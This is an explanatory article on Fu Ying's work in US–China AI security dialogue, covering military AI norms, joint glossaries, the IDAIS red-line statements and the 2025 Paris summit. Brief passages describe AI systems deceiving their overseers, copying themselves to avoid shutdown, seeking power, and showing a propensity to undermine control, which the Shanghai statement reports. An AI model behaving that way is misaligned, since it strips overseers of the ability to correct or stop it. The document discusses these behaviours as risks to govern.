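# Fu Ying on US–China cooperation to manage AI security risks

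## Who is Fu Ying, and how did she come to write about AI?

Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister and the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She writes and speaks about the risks of artificial intelligence. In Paris in February 2025, she argued that people will find a way to keep AI under control if China and the United States work together, but that the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand if countries use advanced AI against each other (CISS, *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, counts her among China's "key policy entrepreneurs" on AI, meaning people outside government who promote policy ideas to it.

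### From embassies to AI

Fu Ying came to AI late, after a career in diplomacy. According to the biographical note to her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, as vice foreign minister, and as chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She was chair of the committee when she gave a dinner speech, *Peace and Sharing Makes the World a Better Place*, at the sixth World Peace Forum, the security conference that Tsinghua hosts. Early in the speech, she discussed a joint project of Chinese and American think tanks. She was already familiar with unofficial contact with Americans before it involved AI.

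By July 2018 Fu was speaking about AI. That month she gave a keynote as vice-chair of the same committee, according to the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2019). She said Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that the new technology threatened mankind and that countries should cooperate to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI". Lora Saalman, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, spoke on three AI panels at that summer's World Peace Forum. The EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* reports that Saalman thought the discussions were more than academic because people like Fu were chairing them.

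Fu Ying, a specialist in foreign relations, took up machine learning partly because her whole profession was doing so. In *The Future Has Come. Cooperation Hasn't*, An Gang (2019), a fellow at CISS, described his own colleagues, Beijing's scholars of China–US relations, as cramming both the history of the Cold War and the effects of new technology, above all AI. He took this as a sign that China was ready for strategic competition, a less comfortable reading than Fu's.

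### The 2019 paper

Tsinghua set up CISS in late 2018, and the centre opened its report series with a paper by Fu on AI and international relations. The paper also appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of International Politics* in April 2019, and Brian Tse and Jeffrey Ding translated it into English. According to the centre's one-line abstract, *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), AI will affect the international order through the "configuration" of states (roughly, who holds how much power) and through norms (the rules that states expect each other to keep).

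Fu first narrows the subject. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), which draws on her paper at several points, quotes her as confining the discussion to "the AI technologies and relevant applications that we know of". By this she meant systems that run on computing power, algorithms and data, and that use deep learning, the training of large layered networks on many examples. She did not want the discussion to focus on possible future technologies. The restriction makes sense in a paper about states, since diplomats can hardly negotiate over machines that nobody can yet describe. But she defined these technologies by their ingredients rather than their abilities. Today's large language models use the same three ingredients and deep learning, so her definition, read literally, includes systems far more capable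 than any she could have had in mind in 2019.

Fu Ying believes that a state with a commanding lead in AI will quickly turn it into an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield. The arms control association says AI affects the balance of power through speed, because software can find a target and react faster than a human opponent can think, and people may have to leave fighting in cyberspace to software. It says AI also shifts power outside the battlefield by widening the gap between rich and poor economies and rearranging supply chains.

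Fu then qualified the claim, writing that "a great deal of uncertainty" remained about how far AI would change military affairs and in what form. Experts were still looking at its effects from one angle at a time, and she warned that without a view of the whole, states might build "a new Maginot line". The original was the chain of forts on France's eastern border that German armies went around in 1940. Her two positions are compatible, but if nobody knows what form the advantage will take, it is hard to be sure that it will come quickly or overwhelm anyone.

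Norms are harder to define, but a list of open questions from the association, not from Fu, suggests what unsettling them would involve. The law of war requires distinction, which means attacking only military targets, and proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. The association asks whether those rules apply to AI weapons or whether such weapons need rules of their own. It also asks whether the maker or the user is responsible for damage an AI weapon does, and whether a state is responsible if a weapon it sent crosses a border without permission. These questions show why a paper on the balance of power had to address norms too, because the existing rules assume that a person makes the decisions and can be held to account.

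The proposed remedy was six principles for AI: well-being, security, sharing, peace, rule of law and cooperation. The association credits the list to the Tsinghua centre as an institution. It reports that the centre admitted the principles were vague and abstract, and would need work with foreign experts to find what everyone could accept. The admission was candid and accurate, since no government would object to any of the six. By the association's count, the world already had more than 40 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had found that none of them covered more than 65 percent of what the others proposed. CISS's contribution was the plan to work on the list with foreigners. The association doubted that this would lead to a treaty, and thought a Soviet–American style agreement on algorithms was unlikely while the major powers were on such bad terms.

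### The World Peace Forum session and track-two dialogue

The centre brought foreign experts to Beijing for its session on AI technology and governance at the World Peace Forum on 9 July 2019. Fu moderated the session. According to CISS, she said China was "leading the world" in writing norms and cited two sets of principles that Chinese bodies had just published. But she also said that the risks crossed borders, so countries had to look for a way to govern AI through dialogue.

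Her guests disagreed about the danger. Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought AI was unlikely to change most military systems in the foreseeable future, or to open a huge gap in military strength as long as countries kept cooperating on basic research. His view directly contradicts the claim in Fu's paper. Saalman, by then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, saw AI both steadying relations between armed states, through better early warning, and destabilizing them, through arms races. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, warned against making policy too early, because even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do only one thing.

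CISS used the session to release the second report in its series, *Risks and Governance of AI from the Perspective of Chinese Youth*. Yu Yang, an associate professor at Tsinghua, led the work, and two third-year students of electronic engineering presented it. They said that experts worry about AI in politics, war and security, while young Chinese people worry about jobs, consumption and their personal information. CISS called the document a "pre-research report" and gave no sample size in its account of the launch, so the finding is only suggestive. Still, it was an odd report for a security centre to publish so early, because it suggested that young people did not share the centre's concerns.

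Public forums with journalists present let people air their views but are poor places to bargain, so Fu and her centre turned to track-two dialogue, which means unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries, who do not bind their governments. (Official talks are track one.) A retired vice minister can float an idea that a serving one could not, because her government can disown it and nobody will treat it as an offer. She can then report the other side's reaction to people in office. Zhu Rongsheng, who has an interest in promoting such talks as an expert attached to CISS, argued in China-US Focus in April 2024 that they help to avert security risks and feed ideas into international norms. Because the talks are unofficial, however, nothing the participants agree obliges anyone to act. The South China Morning Post reported that Fu has led one such dialogue since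 October 2019 with John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings.

### Beside Kissinger and Schmidt

A month after those talks began, on 21 November 2019, Fu spoke about AI at the New Economy Forum at Yanqi Lake, outside Beijing. She shared the stage with two of the best-known American voices on AI, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who had asked to join the session, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Kissinger feared that AI might end the age of reason that began with the Enlightenment. Fu made a narrower point. CISS later published her notes in Chinese and English as *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* ("Fu Ying's remarks on AI at the New Economy Forum"; Fu, 2020).

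She began by saying that superintelligence was still far off, although AI had already surpassed humans at some specific tasks and the range of those tasks was growing fast. This view was common in 2019. Seven years later, AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Her main argument did not depend on the forecast. She said the United States led in invention and China in large-scale use, so the two had a greater duty than others to think ahead. But before they could discuss what to do about AI, they had to decide whether to work together or become enemies. She cited the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow went through several crises, some of which threatened to destroy mankind, before they accepted limits on themselves. She asked whether the world needed a bigger crisis this time. The comparison can also be used to argue against her, since the superpowers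 reached their arrangements while they were still enemies, which suggests that friendship need not come first.

She then described the Chinese government's policy. Lawmakers usually wait for society to agree before they write rules, but AI needs rules as soon as a product is in use. The government responded by encouraging industry and issuing general guidelines. A committee under the science ministry had published eight principles, separate from the six that CISS put forward, and the government planned to set up 20 pilot zones by 2023 to test them. Rules to protect children's data online had just come into force. She said China's rules would have to connect with those of other countries, particularly America's.

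She also argued that neither country could monopolise progress. Chinese and American researchers had written more than 4,000 papers together between 2013 and 2017. American firms led in semiconductors, while China had the largest market of users, which helps developers improve their algorithms faster. If Washington forced the two economies apart, she said, China would find other partners or build its own technology, and American companies would lose ground. This is an early form of the case against US technology restrictions that she has since made at greater length. These notes do not include the warning about machines gaining the upper hand that she later recalled giving in 2019.

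In one passage, Fu said that American fear of China came partly from a misreading of the government's 2017 plan for AI, which aimed to make China one major centre of innovation and not the only one. She therefore argued that China should publish good translations of its important documents. Her point about the plan is fair, but her own remarks lost some of their meaning in English. In the Chinese text, she gives the goal for 2030 as reaching a "world-leading level" overall in AI theory, technology and applications, and becoming a major centre. The English version of her notes has China moving "to the forefront". *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (Fu, 2019), the edited version that China-US Focus ran in December 2019, mentions only the major centre and omits the "world-leading" goal, the part most likely to worry an American reader.

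### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) causes a more lasting difficulty because it means both safety and security, which English speakers treat as separate kinds of technological risk. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that safety usually means preventing harm in general, such as harm from a fault in an aircraft, while security implies an adversary. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English-language commentators argued over what the change meant, but the two names would be identical in Chinese if both words were translated as *anquan*.

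People disagree about how much this hides. In December 2024, large Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge on AI *anquan* and released it in Chinese and English. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as a case of "imagined convergence", in which foreigners see their own worries in a Chinese text because the English version says "safety". The same article reports the view of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who accepts that the term is ambiguous in Chinese policy documents but argues that it has begun to include international concerns, including the fear that AI could threaten human existence. Both views could be right if they apply to different documents.

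In English versions of Fu's texts, *anquan* is translated as both "security" and "safety". One of the government's eight principles appears as "security and controllability" in her November 2019 notes, but as "safety and controllability" in her later essay on major-power responsibility. The notes end with a call for "safe, reliable and responsible AI", where "safe" also translates *anquan*. Translators at DigiChina, a Stanford project, used both words when they put the government's principles into English, writing "safe/secure".

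A Chinese speaker can draw the distinction without having two words for it. At the July 2019 session, Zhang Bo, who directed Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, separated the dangers of an immature technology from those of a "double-edged sword" that people can abuse, which is close to the English division. Fu did not draw it in November 2019 or in Paris in 2025. In Paris, she grouped the concerns into those arising from the use of AI, from the development of the technology itself, and from geopolitical interference. Accidents and attacks can both happen in use and in development, so her categories don't correspond to the English ones.

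## What did she propose for military AI, and what have the talks with American experts produced?

The experts who began the track-two dialogue in October 2019 agreed to keep their findings confidential. Fourteen months later, Fu and Allen (2020) made some of them public in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, published in the American magazine Noema. It consists of two separate essays, one by Fu Ying and one by John Allen of Brookings, so her proposals are her own or the Chinese team's, except where she says that both sides agreed. The proposals concern AI-enabled weapons, which use AI for tasks such as finding, selecting or striking targets, with or without a human decision.

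### Rules instead of a ban

Some experts want a complete ban on weapons that can identify and kill people on their own. Fu reports their argument that such weapons should not hold power over human life. She did not dispute this, but replied that governments would not agree on a ban, that any negotiations would drag on, and that at the current rate of progress the militarization of AI was "all but inevitable". She thought it more practical to make AI-enabled weapons comply with existing international law and to have countries work together to prevent the risks.

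Her forecast has held up so far. Governments have argued about lethal autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014. In a 2023 report for CISS, Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues found them still divided over how to define such weapons and how much control people must keep over the use of force. Albergotti (2025), in *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold*, described China and the United States as investing heavily in drones and missiles that can find, follow and destroy targets. More recently, Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, gave a lecture at Tsinghua. According to Yang, in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, a major global convention was still unlikely in the short term.

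But a ban can start without every country, as the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines did. Most states have joined it, although China, Russia and the United States have not. In her reply, Fu considers whether the major powers would sign a ban, but not whether other states should go ahead without them.

She saw three dangers in these weapons. The first is technical defects, which may leave an attacker unable to confine a strike, so that it kills civilians and widens the conflict. She doubted that existing AI could reliably tell military targets from civilian ones or limit civilian harm. The second is data, because training sets contain biases and an enemy can tamper with them. A reconnaissance system trained on contaminated data may give a false report that leads commanders to move forces. The third, which she called "the ultimate challenge", is getting people and machines to work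 together. Machines lack common sense and any feeling of responsibility, and people cannot easily see how a machine reaches a result. She feared that these gaps could turn a battlefield clash into an international crisis.

The reconnaissance example is a good argument for her approach. In it, a person makes the decision on bad advice and no machine fires anything, so a ban on weapons that kill on their own would not prevent the mistake. Her doubts about targeting count against her approach. If AI cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, no rule will make an AI weapon lawful unless a person makes that judgement.

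Fu wanted a threshold for human involvement because, she wrote, AI-enabled weapons "can hardly tell what attacks are necessary, appropriate and balanced". She argued that human commanders must therefore keep the initiative. She also wanted limits on the damage a strike may do. Armed forces would have to collect training data lawfully and in sufficient quantity, label it accurately and watch for tampering. She did not say where the threshold lies, how much damage is too much or how much data is enough. Her ban on decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk" is also far too wide as worded. By her own account, machines cannot reproduce human responsibility, so the ban would cover all decision aids.

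Fu wrote that the two teams had discussed "off-limits areas" for AI-enabled weapons, but she did not list any. In her later essay on major-power responsibility, she said the project aimed at shared norms such as a ban on using AI-enabled weapons against civilian infrastructure, including nuclear power plants and large dams. This is the most practical of her ideas, because such sites are few and do not move, and a weapon could store a list of them. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already restricts attacks on dams and nuclear power stations with any weapon, subject to exceptions. China has joined the protocol, but the United States has not. If a new rule covered only AI-enabled weapons, a state outside the protocol would be freer to hit a dam with an ordinary missile than with an AI-enabled one. Allen listed off-limits targets among the subjects of the talks, but not among the points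 of agreement.

### Five grades of autonomy

The Chinese side proposed grading weapons by how much they do without people. Fu's essay gives five grades as an example: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. She hoped that grading would make it easier to protect the human role. But she didn't define the grades, and their order is puzzling because "partially automated" doesn't ordinarily mean more automated than "semi-automated".

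Two navies could announce the same grade of automation even if one leaves the decision to fire to a person and the other leaves it to software. In a hypothetical example, a warship has an air-defence battery whose AI sorts radar contacts into friendly, neutral and hostile. On the manual setting, the battery fires at a contact marked hostile only when an officer presses a button. On the countdown setting, it fires in eight seconds unless the officer cancels. On the automatic setting, it fires at whatever meets its criteria until someone turns it off. If the officer is confused or distracted, the ship holds its fire on the manual setting but launches on the countdown setting. An engineer could honestly call the countdown setting either "conditionally" or "highly" automated.

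Four of the five names also appear in the standard scale for self-driving cars, which defines them. A "conditionally" automated car drives itself, but the driver must take over when asked. Borrowing that definition would not help much, because a driver may get several seconds' notice, while an officer facing a fast missile may get almost none. A usable scale would have to state, for each grade, who picks the target, who approves the shot and what happens if the person does nothing.

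### What Allen stressed

Allen described the same meetings mostly as a set of questions. He listed four topics:

- whether some targets or regions should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons
- how human oversight and the rule of proportionality could prevent unintended escalation
- whether to limit the data used in training, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's data
- what part the two countries should play in building international norms

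He then gave three points that both teams affirmed. First, AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly distinction and proportionality, and both developers and operators should be responsible for that compliance. Second, the weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Third, the two sides should keep talking. The five grades are not among these points. He added that the points were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'.

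Allen worried that without regular official talks, each military would have to guess what the other was building and would build more to be safe. He thought agreement would become harder once armed forces had written AI into their plans and paid for it. Fu also wanted official talks, but she gave more space to what states should forbid. She ended by defending her government's policy with a list of what Beijing had already offered, including Xi Jinping's proposal for a G20 meeting on AI and a data security initiative from the foreign minister, Wang Yi. Allen offered no similar defence of Washington's policy.

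They also differed on the law, as Allen kept to the rules on how armies fight, while Fu added the UN Charter's limits on using force at all. Those limits allow a state defending itself to use only as much force as the attack warrants. Software that picks a bad target can cause a breach of the rules on civilian harm. The limit on self-defence mainly concerns the leaders who decide how hard to hit back, so AI affects compliance with it chiefly by advising them.

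### How the talks work

The idea for the talks came from the American side. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants, CISS's deputy director Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings approached Fu after the World Peace Forum session of July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said people in both capitals were speaking of an arms race while the two sides had little contact. He thought norms on AI might begin between the superpowers and spread from there, as norms on nuclear weapons had. Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

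In the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI fails. If a military believes its rival does not understand the dangers and will rush its weapons into service, it has a reason to cut corners too. Evidence that the rival understands the dangers weakens that reason but does not remove it, since the people who wrote the memos do not run weapons programmes.

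Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford introduced short hypothetical crises and later full war games. She wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. When the experts met in person, Chinese and American players could sit on the same team and work through a crisis that began with an AI error in a conventional war. The exercises also exposed disagreements, because each side's choice of scenarios showed the other what it feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone kept stressing the need for a human in the loop.

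The teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online that October. By January 2025 they had held eleven rounds. The talks were unofficial, but some participants were close to the armed forces. In October 2021, CISS named Zhu Qichao of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology as the Chinese project lead. Industry also took part. CISS (2024) listed Michael Sellitto of the American AI company Anthropic among the speakers at the tenth round, in Bali.

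Xiao and Zhu wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the talks between Chinese and American experts "progressed haltingly" between 2019 and 2024, and Xiao said at the Brookings discussion that new sanctions sometimes made them harder. The two sides agreed most clearly on nuclear weapons. Brookings reported in spring 2024 that both teams thought humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use them. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over that decision, though the timing alone does not show that the experts persuaded them.

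Even that principle covers only part of the problem. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026), a collection of essays from the Chinese team, the scholar Qi Haotian warns that AI enters strategic decisions at many points. A president may keep sole control of the launch order and still rely on software for the warning that an attack is under way.

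### Two glossaries

The teams found early on that they used the same words for different things, so they started to compare definitions. Xiao said the teams took encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of work. Each team wrote its own glossary, although *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), a report for the state newspaper China Daily, called the result a "shared glossary". The American glossary is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the first Chinese one is CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

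The two sides' entries on autonomous weapons differ widely. The American team used the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator could step in. The Chinese team quoted a paper that their government submitted to the UN in 2022, which divides such weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable". An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that humans cannot predict. If a weapon must have all five features, as the wording suggests, a ban on unacceptable weapons would cover very few. The warship's battery on its automatic setting is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not unacceptable under the Chinese government's test because the officer can turn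 it off.

The two teams come closer on "meaningful human control", but they define it differently. The American entry requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon. The Chinese team noted that the phrase is not an official military term and understood it to mean that a person confirms the weapon's actions at critical points, such as target verification and the moment before the strike. An officer could meet that definition by pressing "confirm" at every point without understanding the radar picture, which would not satisfy the American entry.

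The Chinese definition of loss of control is broader than the Brookings one. Brookings defines it as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system can deceive them or copy itself. The Chinese entry, which the military lawyer Li Qiang wrote for CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers a system that fails to operate in line with its intended objectives. Read literally, this includes ordinary malfunctions that an operator can quickly correct. Li also listed terrorists gaining knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from AI as a form of loss of control. An American would probably call this misuse.

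Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the terms, saw the main value in learning why the two sides define them differently. Such differences could matter in a crisis, when a message about "loss of control" might mean either that a drone has a fault or that nobody can stop it.

### From weapons to wider AI risks

The talks have since moved beyond weapons. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The thirteenth round, in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025, dealt with how to grade AI risks. Participants worked through scenarios involving non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently (CISS, 2025). More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026. They discussed what loss of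 control means, how to grade risks, and the misuse of AI by non-state actors (CISS, 2026).

Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by members of both delegations, started from the usual formula, which defines risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. Risks are hard to grade this way because nobody has an accepted method for estimating how probable an AI-powered military crisis is. States could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, favoured dealing with the systems closest to use while watching for new ones, since an immature technology may advance suddenly.

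In the same publication, Colin Kahl, who heads the American delegation, explained that an agreement would be hard to verify because two drones may look identical although only one carries the AI software, and letting the other side inspect the code could expose military secrets. He therefore suggested steps that need less inspection, such as giving notice of exercises with AI-enabled weapons and promising not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. He also proposed requiring a person to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters between the two militaries, such as when one intercepts the other's aircraft. This is more precise than Fu's threshold for human involvement because he specifies both the occasion and the act. Sun warned, however, that the human role in many systems is a formality. These are individual members' suggestions, and neither government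 has adopted them as a package.

### Who leads the talks now

CISS's account of the Dubai round mistakenly calls Kahl a former deputy secretary of defense. He was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, a less senior post, and CISS (2024) had given his title correctly after the Bali round.

On the Chinese side, CISS director Da Wei spoke in Dubai. Xiao Qian represented the dialogue at a UN conference in Geneva in mid-2026, on stage with David Edelman of the American team. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who has long helped run the project, introduced her as Edelman's Chinese counterpart.

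Fu Ying addressed the third round in 2020 and the fifth in 2021. CISS named other people as its speakers at the Bali and Dubai rounds, and it named nobody in its short account of the 2026 Munich round. She seems to have handed the talks over to her colleagues, though she may still advise them in private.

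## What does she say about the risks of advanced AI, and what did she do at the Paris summit?

In 2019 Fu Ying wanted to discuss only existing AI, and in 2020 she focused on weapons. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can do many different tasks, made those limits hard to keep after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2024 she signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which opens with a warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Less than five years earlier, she had told Kissinger and Schmidt that superintelligence was still far off.

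### Three signatures

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts issue joint statements on the risks of advanced AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023. The participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, marks Fu as a signatory of the Beijing statement of March 2024, the Venice statement of September 2024 and the Shanghai statement of July 2025, but has no mark beside her name for Oxford.

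The marks are incomplete. Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, have none for Shanghai, although Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* ("'AI godfather' Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists"), reported that both signed there. So Fu's missing Oxford mark is weaker evidence that she did not sign there than her three marks are that she signed elsewhere. Signing does not prove attendance, and the FAR.AI page lists her as present only at Shanghai.

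In Beijing, the signatories proposed five red lines:

- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- It should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- It should not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
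- It should not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Most of these lines forbid an ability, whether or not anyone uses it, so the signatories made developers responsible for testing for it in advance. They also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and an international audit to decide whether a country's rules were good enough for it to sell into world markets. Unlike the vague principles that CISS put forward in 2019, the audit would draw objections from many governments. Beijing would probably be one of them, since it guards its sovereignty closely, so it is surprising that a former Chinese vice minister signed the proposal.

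The Berggruen Institute, which had helped pay for Fu's talks with the Americans, co-hosted the Venice meeting. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories asked states to treat safety research as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over what AI can do. Fu had argued for something similar since 2019, but the specific measures were new. A developer whose model passed a set level of ability would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince scientists that the design was safe, and independent auditors would check it. Governments would also agree on contingency plans for serious accidents and pay for research into ways of verifying each other's claims.

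In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories described behaviour that researchers had already observed. They wrote that some AI systems showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and they called for red lines that an international body could verify. Scientists convened these meetings, and Fu attended as an expert on governance. She endorsed the statements by signing them, but it is unclear which parts she would have written herself.

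### The panel in Paris

Two events in January 2025 shaped Fu Ying's appearance at the Paris AI Action Summit that February. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and powerful model that anyone could download, and Bengio and 96 other experts published the International AI Safety Report. Britain had commissioned the report, a review of the evidence, after its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

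Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese government's delegation, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. Fu came separately, invited by the Tony Blair Institute to discuss the science of AI safety with Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to the Biden administration. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* misstated her status by calling her "a representative of China", though she did spend much of her time explaining Chinese policy.

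According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she began by teasing Bengio about the "very, very long" report. She thanked him for it, said the Chinese translation was about 400 pages, and admitted she had not finished it. She described China's AI development since 2017 as an "explosive period" and said the Chinese moved faster than the West, "but it's full of problems", without saying what they were.

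After the panel, Fu spoke at a closed-door dinner. On 11 February, Chinese institutions held the launch event for their counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The next day, the South China Morning Post published her *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), in which she offered China's experience as a lesson in balancing progress with safety.

CISS published a summary on 15 February. It covers her speech and conversations as well as the panel, so a remark that appears only there may come from the dinner. CISS left out the jokes about Bengio's report and wrote that the report had received much attention in China and that Fu found one sentence in it particularly thought-provoking. The summary's closest equivalent to "full of problems" is a line about risks and challenges emerging as AI spreads. The BBC wrote of "heated exchanges", while CISS's Chinese text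 describes a lively discussion that was serious but had some humour. The remarks the BBC quoted sound more like teasing than anger, so CISS may have been closer on the tone.

Accounts of her warning about the machines also differ. In CISS's English version, if countries use advanced AI against each other, the machines are "more likely to gain the upper hand". Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, a report for the South China Morning Post, quoted her as fearing that the probability of the machine winning "will be high". *Fu Ying says international cooperation only viable way* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported that she warned AI could beat humankind if countries confronted it on their own. That version leaves out her main point, which was about countries using AI against each other.

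Fu's warning is less optimistic about cooperation in Chinese than in English. In English, she says that with cooperation "we'll find a way to keep AI under control". In Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) ("Fu Ying on AI safety and governance during the Paris AI Action Summit"), she says only that humanity should then have a chance of controlling the machines. The Chinese wording is easier to defend, because two cooperating governments could still fail to solve the technical problem.

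### Two levels of risk

Fu said that most people in China look at AI safety on two levels, and she added geopolitical interference as a third. One of the two is the risk of applying AI. A hospital program that misreads scans would be an example. She said the use of AI was spreading fast in finance, city management, health care and scientific research. According to CISS, she said the government had responded with laws and guidelines, building on its experience of regulating the internet and trying to balance innovation against risk.

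Fu Ying's account of Chinese regulation is most convincing for the risks that worry the Communist Party most. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) list Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms (2021), deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023). But they found that the safety assessments under the 2023 regulation focus mainly on politically sensitive content, so a chatbot could pass one and still give a patient dangerous advice.

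The other level is the risk from the technology's own development, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. A model that copies itself to avoid being shut down would be an example. As evidence that China takes this level seriously, Fu cited mostly diplomatic steps, including the government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, its signature on the Bletchley Declaration, and a Chinese-led UN resolution of July 2024 that more than 140 countries supported. None of these requires a Chinese developer to test a model for loss of control, and the UN resolution is about helping countries build their AI capacity.

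She could have cited a stronger sign from inside China, the Party leadership's July 2024 goal of establishing a system to supervise AI safety. Another sign came in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, when the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official account included the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues read this as a hint of regulation to come. When they wrote in June 2025, they had not yet seen the international talks lead to rigorous safety testing of China's most advanced models.

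Fu's scheme has no separate level for deliberate misuse. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of Bengio's report, lists three main categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. Fu sorts risks by where they arise, so a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack falls under "application", along with the misread scan. The two cases need different remedies, and that difference largely explains her disagreement with Bengio about open source.

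### Why China launched a network

Fu also had to explain why China had no AI safety institute (AISI), a state-backed body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI. She said China had an equivalent, set up with government support. She was referring to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but called it a network, the literal translation of its Chinese name. She said a network let everyone take part and share what they knew, and on the panel she joked that there were already lots of institutes.

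Other observers give less flattering reasons for the network design. During 2024, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's AI safety institute, and some websites claimed to represent one. Singer and colleagues argue that a network spared the government from picking a winner. The Geopolitechs writer, who attended several side events in Paris, suspected that Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not decided what it wanted. Fu's explanation is compatible with both, since a government that lets everyone in does not have to choose between them. The design was also not unique to China, since Canada, France and India had built their counterparts from existing organisations.

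Tsinghua I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) lists eight members. Three are academic institutions (Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences), and three are laboratories or institutes (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute). The other two are research bodies under the industry ministry. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, works on AI standards and testing. The other mainly serves industry. Singer and colleagues were surprised to see it included and thought it might be there to argue for development against the members who worry about safety.

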